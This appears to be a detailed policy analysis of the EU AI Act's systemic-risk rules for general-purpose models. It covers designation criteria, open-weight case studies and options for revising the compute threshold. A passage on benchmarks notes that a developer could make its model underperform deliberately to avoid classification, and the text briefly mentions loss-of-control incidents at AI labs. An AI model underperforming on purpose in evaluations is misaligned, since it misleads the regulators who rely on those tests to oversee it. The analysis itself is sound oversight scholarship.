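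The most convincing reading is that a model enters the upper tier because of its high capabilities and can leave it if the provider proves that it presents no systemic risk. This fits both articles and leaves the burden of proof on the provider. The disagreement matters mainly for guardrails, which Hacker and colleagues would take into account and the Commission would not. It could also matter if the Commission designated a model that its provider had not notified, because the provider could demand evidence of an actual systemic risk.

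Developers of open-weight models would gain little if Hacker and colleagues were right. Near-perfect guardrails are implausible when users can retrain the model. Developers would also struggle to argue that the risks cannot spread through other companies' products, since anyone can download the weights and build on them. Their most realistic argument is still that the model's capabilities are weak.

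Hacker and colleagues' own analysis of the word "specific" would help Meta. They conclude that the Act covers a risk only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones. A danger that Llama shares with many weaker models would not qualify, however serious. They consider this a flaw in the Act because older models can also cause widespread harm.

### Has any developer filed a rebuttal?

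No developer appears to have said publicly that it has filed a rebuttal, and the European Commission does not appear to have published a decision accepting or rejecting one. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission's account of the year before enforcement began, mentions information from providers and "technical compliance dialogues" about their risk management, but no rebuttals.

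The absence of a public rebuttal would be only weak evidence that no provider has tried, because Article 52 does not require the provider to announce one or the Commission to publish its decision. If the Commission published its official list of systemic-risk models, the absence of a well-known model above the threshold would be an indirect clue that a rebuttal had succeeded.

Developers also have good reasons not to have filed. Those with the strongest models have little chance of success, and those with large models from before August 2025 can wait. The developers most likely to benefit now are those that have recently trained a large but unremarkable model, and they may not want to tell the Commission or their customers how far it is behind the strongest models.

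## Can the Commission designate a model below the threshold?

The European Commission can designate any general-purpose model as a systemic-risk model if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models already in that category, even if the model's training compute was below the threshold. The Commission had not announced any designations by early December 2026. The most likely open-weight candidates are models with strong results in a dangerous field such as hacking, because the Commission can download and test a model but can't count its users.

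### How designation works

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 90* page gives two grounds for an alert. The panel must have reason to suspect either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or that it meets the conditions for the upper tier in Article 51. The panel must give its reasons, and the alert must contain at least:

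- a point of contact at the provider;
- a description of the relevant facts and the reasons for the alert;
- any other information the panel considers relevant, including what it has found out for itself.

A simple majority of the panel's members must support an alert, according to *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a copy of the implementing rules on Springlex, a website that republishes EU law. The panel has 60 members, so at least 31 must agree. The panel can later correct or withdraw the alert.

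Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about a concrete risk, so on a strict reading, an alert that a model merely meets the Article 51 conditions can't start a designation. This makes little practical difference, because the Commission can act on the same evidence on its own initiative.

The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert. After informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, it may use its powers to request information and evaluate the model. The panel should find it easier to build a case against an open-weight model than a closed one, since its members can download the model and test it without the developer's help.

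The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, and the Guidelines set no grace period. A Chinese developer that had relied on the open-source exemptions would need a representative and technical documentation from that day. The model's weights would usually be public by then, so the decision would come too late to require testing before release. The designation should also cover later versions built on the same pre-training run, and it would have more effect on those.

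A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation six months after it is made. Under Article 52(5), the request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must take the request into account but does not have to reassess the model. If it does reassess the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait six months from that decision before asking again.

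Because the reasons must be new, a provider can't use this procedure to argue that the Commission was wrong from the start, and would have to take that argument to the EU courts. But it could argue that its model has since fallen far behind the most advanced models. Providers of designated models can therefore ask for the designation to be removed as their models age. The Act does not clearly give providers a similar option for models above the compute threshold, such as Llama 3.1 405B.

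### What are the Annex XIII criteria?

Annex XIII, reproduced in Springlex's *Annex XIII* (2024), lists seven criteria that the Commission must consider. Only the criterion on business users includes a number.

| Criterion | What can the Commission find out about a downloadable model? |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | The exact number, from the published files |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens | Only what the developer discloses |
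| (c) Training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use | An estimate, unless the developer supplies figures |
| (d) Types of input and output, including special types such as biological sequences, and the state of the art for each | The types, from the files; the state of the art, by comparing models |
| (e) Benchmark results, range of tasks, ability to learn new ones, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Most of it, by running the model |
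| (f) Reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users established in the EU | Only users who register with a service |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | Only users who register with a service |

Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment", so a model doesn't have to meet every criterion. The first three criteria overlap because compute depends on the other two, but they can support different conclusions about a mixture-of-experts model. The annex doesn't specify whether to count all of such a model's parameters or only the active ones.

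Criterion (e) is the most useful one for designating a capable model that took little compute to train. In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission writes that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" for designation. Users choose the tools for an open-weight model, so the Commission would learn little from testing the model alone. It should test the model with the web browsers and programming tools that people are likely to give it.

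The two criteria about users are hard to apply to open-weight models, because someone can download a model from an open page and run it at home without registering. Download counts are a poor substitute, because an automated system may download the same file every day and a bank may serve its entire staff from one copy. The developer knows who has registered for its own hosted service, but other companies may also host the model.

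The presumption in criterion (f) applies when a model "has been made available to" 10,000 registered business users. It is more sensible to read this as covering only businesses that registered to use the model than to count every business with an account on the repository that hosts it. The literal reading would avoid the problem above, since a repository may have 10,000 European businesses among its account holders, but nearly every public upload would then qualify, even if nobody downloaded it.

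The Commission can find that an open-weight model has a large reach even with fewer than 10,000 registrations, because that figure creates a presumption, not a minimum. Surveys of companies, or the number of modified versions that people publish, could also serve as evidence.

### Applying the criteria to GLM-5.3

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, is a good test case. It was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, yet it was the best open-weight model at hacking in Epoch AI's October comparison.

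| Criterion | Evidence | Does it favour designation? |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 754 billion, of which 40 billion are active, if it is the same size as GLM-5.1 | Slightly |
| Data | The estimates assume 20 to 40 trillion tokens | Data missing |
| Compute | 4.8–9.6 × 10^24 FLOP for GLM-5.1's pre-training; later training adds an unknown amount | No, though the top of the range is close to the threshold |
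| Input and output | Text, including program code | Neither way |
| Capabilities and autonomy | Turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, but was six to seven months behind closed models | Yes for hacking, though the lag counts against it |
| EU business users | No reliable figure | Data missing |
| Registered end-users | No reliable figure | Data missing |

The Commission's main difficulty would be the standard of comparison. Article 51(1)(b) requires capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines by reference to the most advanced models. Z.ai could argue that a model half a year behind the most advanced models is not equivalent to them.

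Recital 111 is worded more loosely, allowing designation if a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to "those captured by the set threshold". The threshold captures Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that many newer ones outperform. By that measure, the Commission could easily designate GLM-5.3 and could also have designated DeepSeek-V3. But a recital cannot replace the wording of the article it helps to interpret.

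The Commission would have a stronger case if it argued from GLM-5.3's impact. The closed models that are better at hacking run on their developers' servers, where the developers can monitor and block users. Nobody can do that for a copy of GLM-5.3 on an attacker's own computer, so GLM-5.3 could do as much damage even though it is somewhat weaker. Z.ai might answer that Kimi K3.1 Pro is now the strongest open-weight model overall, but that doesn't show that Kimi is better at hacking.

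Designating GLM-5.3 would be defensible, but open to challenge on the present evidence. Before deciding, the Commission would need to get the token count and the number of European customers from Z.ai, and run its own tests of how much the model can do without human help.

### Should the Commission designate the protein model ESM3?

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed published argument for a designation. It examines ESM3, a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale that don't produce ordinary language. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional structure or keywords for its function, and the model fills in what is missing. This can help researchers design medicines, but it might also help someone design a biological weapon.

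They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They also cite recital 110, which names lower barriers to developing weapons as a systemic risk, and Annex XIII, which mentions biological sequences. They take that mention as a sign that legislators had biological risks in mind. They conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present, but that the Commission could change this by designating it.

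The evidence on risk is thin. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and that their model of an attack simplifies practical obstacles, such as getting materials and laboratory access. They also cite Peppin and others, who consider current biological tools unlikely to add much to the real-world risk, but respond that small gains at several steps can compound. Hypothetically, if an attacker's chance of success at each of four independent steps rose from 20% to 30%, the chance of completing all four would rise about fivefold, from 0.16% to 0.81%. Nobody has measured whether ESM3 produces gains of that size.

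Qureshi and colleagues also attribute a training compute figure to the wrong version of ESM3. The model comes in three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. EvolutionaryScale has published the weights of only a small version, ESM3-open, and offers the larger models through its own service. Qureshi and colleagues focus on the open version and give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, but EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* announcement gives more than 10^24 FLOP for the model with 98 billion parameters.

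The 6 × P × D formula supports the developer's account. At 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, the large model would have processed about 1.8 trillion tokens, or its 771 billion unique tokens a little more than twice. The small one would have had to process the same data about 165 times. If it processed 1.8 trillion tokens too, its training compute was far lower:

C ≈ 6 × 1.4 × 10^9 × 1.8 × 10^12 ≈ 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP

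The small model's training compute is below even the 10^23 FLOP rule of thumb for general-purpose models. The large model exceeds that figure, but its weights are private and EvolutionaryScale filters what users can do with it. The paper's case therefore combines the easy availability of the small model with the compute of the large one.

A bigger obstacle is that the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. Its rule of thumb for identifying them also requires a model to generate language, images or video, and its Guidelines exclude models built only to simulate physical systems. Qureshi and colleagues reply that ESM3 can do many different things with proteins, and that recital 98 treats models with a billion parameters and a large training dataset as general. They see no clear way for ESM3 to qualify under the Guidelines, but there is a narrow one, because the Commission accepts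 that a model outside its rule of thumb can "exceptionally" be general-purpose if it competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks.

Designing, folding and labelling proteins could be seen as distinct tasks or as variations on one, and the choice is a matter of judgement. The Commission's other examples suggest they are variations on one, since it doesn't count a model that only makes music as general-purpose, even if the model can sing lyrics. The mention of "biological sequences" in Annex XIII doesn't settle the question, because the annex applies only to models that are already general-purpose. The phrase could therefore refer to a language model that also reads DNA.

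The case for designating ESM3-open is therefore weak. Qureshi and colleagues would also like the Commission to revise the Guidelines, for instance by counting a model as general if it performs a wide range of tasks within one specialised field. This is the more promising half of their proposal, because the Commission can revise its Guidelines without new legislation. The other half is to amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. That would remove the obstacle altogether but take much longer.

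Designating ESM3 would have little immediate effect. EvolutionaryScale released it in 2024, so the transition period would probably postpone the duties until August 2027. The decision also would not cover two newer protein models, ESMC 6B and ESMFold2, whose weights the research organisation Biohub published in 2026 under the MIT licence. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* describes a risk assessment before release and filters for dangerous sequences on Biohub's own platform, but people who run the downloaded weights don't have to use that platform.

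### What does the developer of a highly capable model below the threshold owe?

If a developer released a model below the threshold that was as close to the frontier as DeepSeek-R1 was in January 2025, the model might have high-impact capabilities under Article 51(1)(a) even if the Commission had not designated it. The Act and the Guidelines suggest different obligations for the developer in that case.

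On one reading, high-impact capabilities alone are enough to make a model a systemic-risk model. In the European Commission's text of Article 51, passing the compute threshold is only a reason to presume that a model has those capabilities. Article 52(1), which does not mention compute, requires the developer to notify the Commission when a model has them. The Commission's own summary of Article 52 refers to models that meet "the compute threshold or high-impact capabilities", though the summary has no legal force. On this reading, the developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks and would have all the upper-tier duties from the moment the model had those capabilities.

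On the other reading, only compute triggers notification. Footnotes in the Guidelines give only two triggers until the Commission adopts further rules: the 10^25 threshold, and the one-third test for modified versions of models with high-impact capabilities. A practical reason for this is that developers can't yet know what score would make a model one of the most advanced. The Act requires "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" for judging capabilities, and the Guidelines leave the details to future delegated acts.

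However, those footnotes concern only notification. In the main text, the Commission writes that a provider must comply "from the moment" its model meets either condition in Article 51(1). Together, the passages could mean that a provider must evaluate its model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents without having to tell the Commission that the model is in the upper tier, though probably no one intended this.

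| | If capability alone is enough | If only compute triggers notification |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Due within two weeks | Not due |
| Upper-tier duties | Apply once the model has high-impact capabilities | Apply from the same moment on the Guidelines' wording, but are hard to enforce before designation |
| If the Commission designates the model | It can treat the lack of notice as a breach and backdate the duties | The duties are certain from the date it informs the provider |

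The first reading fits the Act better, since a presumption is normally only one way of proving something. But the Commission would have trouble fining a developer for not sending a notice that is unnecessary under the Commission's own guidance. The developer is unlikely to face a penalty until the Commission adopts benchmarks or designates the model. A cautious developer could compare its model with the leading models before release and keep the results, or notify the Commission voluntarily.

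### Has the Commission designated any model?

By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no designation or qualified alert under the AI Act. The scientific panel is still new. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced its appointment on 1 June, and the experts first met in person on 23 November. By then they had contributed questions to the information requests about loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. In November they discussed the scope of their first work on subjects including cyber risk and biological weapons, the two dangers at issue with GLM-5.3 and ESM3.

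The panel could have sent an alert without the public knowing. Article 90 requires the Commission to inform the AI Board before acting on an alert, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the alert. A designation would be easier to spot, because the model should appear on the official list of systemic-risk models once the Commission publishes that list.

The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act (European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). That decision concerns the service and does not classify any OpenAI model as a systemic-risk model under the AI Act.

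## Should the threshold change, and what would that do to open-weight models?

The threshold probably should change, but raising it would not be enough. If it rose to 10^26 FLOP, as Microsoft has proposed, the Act would no longer presume that any of the open-weight models assessed above are systemic-risk models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest of them. The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation and has been considering doing so since 2025, but it was still 10^25 FLOP in early December 2026.

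### What the Commission can change

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act, and to add benchmarks and indicators, "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The Commission judges when a change is necessary, and it can raise or lower the thresholds.

The article gives two examples of developments that might justify a change, "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But more efficient hardware makes computing cheaper, so more developers, including smaller ones, can pass 10^25, which is a reason to raise it.

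The Commission can clearly use this power to set a new number or a set of benchmarks. It can probably also adopt a formula that follows the largest training run, since it could publish an updated number at intervals. It probably cannot adopt a test based on the developer's size, because Article 51 classifies models by their capabilities and impact, and a delegated act can change only non-essential parts of a law.

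### Where the review stands

In January 2025, the French government asked the Commission to update the threshold, criteria and indicators before the duties began that August, according to *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025). The Commission did not do so by then. At the end of July, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would tell member states about its plan to update the threshold when the AI Board met on 18 September. The Commission wanted to keep the update separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law.

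In October 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) published six external studies on compute, capabilities, reach and related questions, to inform how the Commission applies the Act. The Digital Omnibus proposal, published that November, did not include a new threshold.

An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites an MLex story. The note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, and it was unclear whether that work would be postponed beyond 2026.

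*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 keeps it at 10^25. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the AI Board's 18 November meeting mentions a review of technological developments but no new threshold. No delegated act on the threshold appears to have followed.

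### Why use compute at all?

*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is the best available first filter. It correlates with capability, and a developer can calculate it cheaply. The threshold is hard to evade, because cutting compute to stay below it usually produces a weaker model. Cloud companies could check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Training cost also rises with compute, so a threshold spares small developers. At the rate DeepSeek reported for V3, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million.

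For open-weight models, the most important advantage of using compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. Benchmark scores are available only after training, and user numbers only after release, when people already have the weights.

Heim and Koessler would use compute to decide which models regulators and developers examine more closely, and then rely on evaluations. They do not think compute alone should determine which safety measures a developer must take. They consider the AI Act largely consistent with this approach. That is a little generous, because once a model passes 10^25 FLOP, its developer must immediately reduce risks and protect the model, as well as investigate it.

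They recommended counting only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew. That part of their advice is out of date because developers now put far more compute into reinforcement learning. Counting only pre-training would give K3.1 Pro the same total as K3.

### How many models are above 10^25?

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models above the threshold includes the four large open-weight models from the summer of 2024. The only models on the list with estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP are Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and neither is open-weight.

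In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that the number of models above 10^25 FLOP will grow quickly, reaching between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. They projected the total compute available for AI, which grows about fourfold a year in their central case. They then assumed that developers would spend 30% to 40% of it on training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

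The forecast could be too low, because the database behind it covers only notable models and so misses some. It could also be too high, because some of the models it counts will never reach the EU market, and others, such as video generators, may not be general-purpose models.

In July 2025, the drafters of the Code of Practice's safety chapter warned that the threshold might soon cover many models that are not among the most advanced. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 *providers* would have systemic-risk duties.

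That assumption is about the number of companies, so comparing it directly with forecasts of how many models will qualify is misleading. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from 12 developers. Adding Moonshot, and possibly DeepSeek, Amazon and Alibaba, gives 13 to 16, though the list is old and other developers may have crossed the threshold since. So the number of companies is still close to what the drafters expected. The stronger objection to the 10^25 threshold is that it covers the wrong models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, which is now far behind the frontier.

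The AI Office's workload depends on both the number of companies and the number of models. It can review a company's safety framework once for several models, but it has to evaluate each model separately. If its evaluation unit stayed at the 36 people that Stan reports, and all 165 models in the median forecast reached the EU, there would be four to five models per staff member.

### Who wants what?

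France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi. France's economy ministry wants to support start-ups such as Mistral. The German government also proposed, in a letter about the Digital Omnibus, that the criteria for high-impact capabilities should go beyond computing power, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*.

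Industry groups mostly want a looser rule. The technology lobby group CCIA complained that the Omnibus did not raise the "outdated compute threshold", according to Euronews (2025). The Business Software Alliance objected that the draft Guidelines relied on a rigid compute test that could misidentify which companies the law covers (BSA, 2025). CERRE, a Brussels think tank, criticises one-dimensional thresholds for departing from the Act's otherwise technologically neutral approach.

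Microsoft made the most specific proposal. In its paper *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, it asked for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and an optional capability test as an alternative to compute thresholds. It also asked the Commission to stop counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, which would loosen the threshold even if the number stayed the same. The German parliament's lobbying register, in *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), records that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to the economy ministry in June 2025.

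Some safety experts, including Yoshua Bengio, also support revising the threshold, but for a different reason. The drafters of the safety chapter want the rules to focus on the most advanced models. They suggested a new threshold, tests based on capabilities, and public enforcement priorities that would limit the duties to risks specific to frontier models. The Commission could publish such priorities without a delegated act.

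Civil society groups have focused on defending the Act. EDRi's *Open letter* (2025), from 52 organisations, academics and other experts, opposed any attempt to delay or reopen it. A delegated act to change the threshold would do neither, because the Act provides for one. The November 2026 open letter asked for full enforcement and for developers' compute claims to be checked, which would matter at any compute threshold.

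### Raising the threshold to 10^26

If the threshold were raised to 10^26 FLOP, every open-weight model assessed above would fall below it. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would be below the threshold even if its true compute were 30% higher. Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP in pre-training, four times as many as Meta used for Llama 4 Scout. Grok 3 or Grok 4 would be the first open-weight model above the new threshold if xAI published its weights.

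A smaller increase would not separate old models from new ones either. The threshold would have to be at least 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to exempt Llama 3.1 405B. That would also exempt K3, whose pre-training took about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP even if Moonshot used 40 trillion tokens. K3.1 Pro would still be covered only if its post-training added another 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, equivalent to about 16 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning. Unless Moonshot used far more compute than these estimates assume, no single compute threshold can exempt Llama, an ageing dense model, and still cover the newer, more capable K3.1 Pro.

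The date of a change would also matter. If a threshold of 10^26 took effect before August 2027, Meta and Nvidia might never have to meet the upper-tier duties for their 2024 models. Moonshot would no longer be presumed to have those duties for K3.1 Pro, and it would no longer need an EU representative if the model's licence and release qualified for the open-source exemptions. The Commission could still designate the model, but would first have to justify doing so.

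Raising the threshold would also relieve the AI Office only temporarily. Kumar and Manning forecast 45 to 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It assumes that the compute of the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, so a tenfold increase in the threshold equals about 18 months of growth.

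A lower threshold would cover efficient models, but also weak ones. At 4 × 10^24 FLOP, it would cover DeepSeek-R1 and the weaker Llama 4 Scout, but still not MiniMax M2.5.

### Following the largest training run

Another option is to cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning expect this rule to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. The steady number would help the AI Office plan, and a moving threshold fits the Act's focus on the most advanced models.

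A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would work poorly for open-weight models. In mid-2024, the largest run on Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 5.0 × 10^24. All four large open-weight models from that summer would have exceeded it. By July 2025, Grok 4, at 5.0 × 10^26, would have raised the threshold to 5.0 × 10^25, and larger runs since then would have raised it further. K3 would need 80 trillion training tokens to reach even the July 2025 threshold.

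If the Commission fixed each model's status at release, the 2024 models would stay in the upper tier while K3.1 Pro stayed out. If it updated their status as the threshold moved, none of them would be in it. Developers would also struggle to predict whether they had to notify the Commission, because competitors often keep the size of their largest training runs secret.

### Testing capabilities

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, describe how a capability test could work. Their study is one of the six that the Joint Research Centre published. The method has four steps:

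1. Experts choose a varied set of benchmarks. The study suggests six, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and part of SWE-bench Verified.
2. A statistical technique called principal component analysis finds which weighted combinations of scores explain most of the differences between models. These weights turn each model's results into one capability score.
3. The regulator picks a reference model, and any model that scores at least as high has high-impact capabilities.
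4. The regulator updates the benchmarks, the reference model and the testing rules every six months.

A model that does badly on individual benchmarks would not have to take the rest, which keeps the cost down.

The choice of reference model largely determines which models fall in the upper tier. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as an illustration and leave the actual choice to the regulator. In DeepSeek's tests, Llama 3.1 405B scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond but lower on software tasks, so it would be near the cutoff. DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4o on all three. With GPT-4o as the reference, the upper tier would include V3, R1 and probably every leading open-weight model since.

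A more recent reference would give a much shorter list. The test could, for example, cover models at least as good as the best closed model available six months earlier. On Raschka's measure, K3.1 Pro would have easily qualified on 3 December 2026, and Ergo would have qualified by less than a week.

Benchmarks also have weaknesses. Microsoft's paper acknowledges that they saturate, meaning leading models score too close to the maximum to tell apart, and that developers replace them often. A developer could also make its model underperform deliberately. That is harder with an open-weight model, because the AI Office can download the files, fine-tune the model and test it again. The more serious problem is that a developer would have to forecast its model's scores to know its duties before training.

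Microsoft's version would do little to keep strong models in the upper tier, because developers would use an optional capability test only when it helps them. Such a test could remove Llama 3.1 405B from the tier but couldn't bring in K3.1 Pro.

Another of the six studies, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model. It argues that some harms, such as those from bias, grow with use regardless of the model's capabilities. A reach test might keep Llama 3.1 405B in the tier, but it is especially hard to count the users of downloadable models.

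### Classifying developers by size

The EU could instead apply the upper-tier duties to companies above a certain revenue or research budget. Companies would know their status in advance, and it would not change with every training run.

Used alone, such a test would cover too much. Nvidia would have systemic-risk duties for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has only 3 billion active parameters, as well as for Nemotron-4 340B. All of Meta's and Amazon's models would also be covered, whatever their compute. If a model had to meet both the test and the 10^25 threshold, Llama 3.1 405B and Nemotron-4 340B would still be covered, but K3.1 Pro might not be if Moonshot was too small.

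Classifying models by their developer's size or wealth would be hard to justify for open weights, since a downloaded model is equally dangerous whether its developer is rich or poor. The Code of Practice already handles size better, by allowing simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies without changing a model's classification.

### How the options compare

The table shows which models each test would cover. "In" means the model would be in the upper tier, leaving aside any designation. The third test uses the largest known run at the time of release. The last two columns use the six-month capability test, with Raschka's gaps in days where he gives them. The developer-size test is missing because its results depend on a limit that nobody has set.

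| Model | 10^25, as now | 10^26 | A tenth of the largest run | Capability test at release | Capability test on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | In | Out | In | In (71) | Out |
| Nemotron-4 340B | In | Out | In | No estimate | Out |
| Grok-2 | Very probably in | Out | In | No estimate | Out |
| Mistral Large 2 | Probably in | Out | In | No estimate | Out |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Out | Out | Probably out | In (130) | Out |
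| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Uncertain | Out | Out | No estimate | Out |
| GLM-5.3 | Probably out | Out | Out | No estimate | Probably out |
| Kimi K3 | Probably in | Out | Out | In (95) | Out |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Very probably in | Out | Out | In (64) | In (93) |
| Amazon Ergo | Uncertain | Out | Out | In, narrowly (175) | In, narrowly (177) |

Only the capability test removes the 2024 models from the systemic-risk category while keeping K3.1 Pro in it. However, it also removes R1 and K3 within months. A fixed reference model would avoid that, but it would fit poorly with the Act's standard, which changes over time.

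The most sensible reform would use both compute and capability. Developers would still notify the Commission of models above 10^25 FLOP, but would also send benchmark results, and only models near the frontier would have the full duties. Another of the six studies, edited by Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), similarly advises reserving the most expensive safety evaluations mainly for models that pass a capability threshold. Excusing models above 10^25 FLOP from the full duties might require amending the Act, though the Commission could get close to the same result by deciding on developers' rebuttals faster.

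The combined test would still miss a future model like R1 unless it also applied below 10^25 FLOP. For instance, developers of models above 10^24 FLOP could run the benchmarks before release and notify the Commission only if the model scored high enough. This would add little work, because most already publish such scores.

The February 2026 note prioritized changing the compute threshold over changing the criteria for systemic risk. If the Commission raises the threshold first and adds a capability test later, it will have to rely on designation in the meantime to cover K3.1 Pro and any stronger open-weight models trained with less compute than the new threshold.
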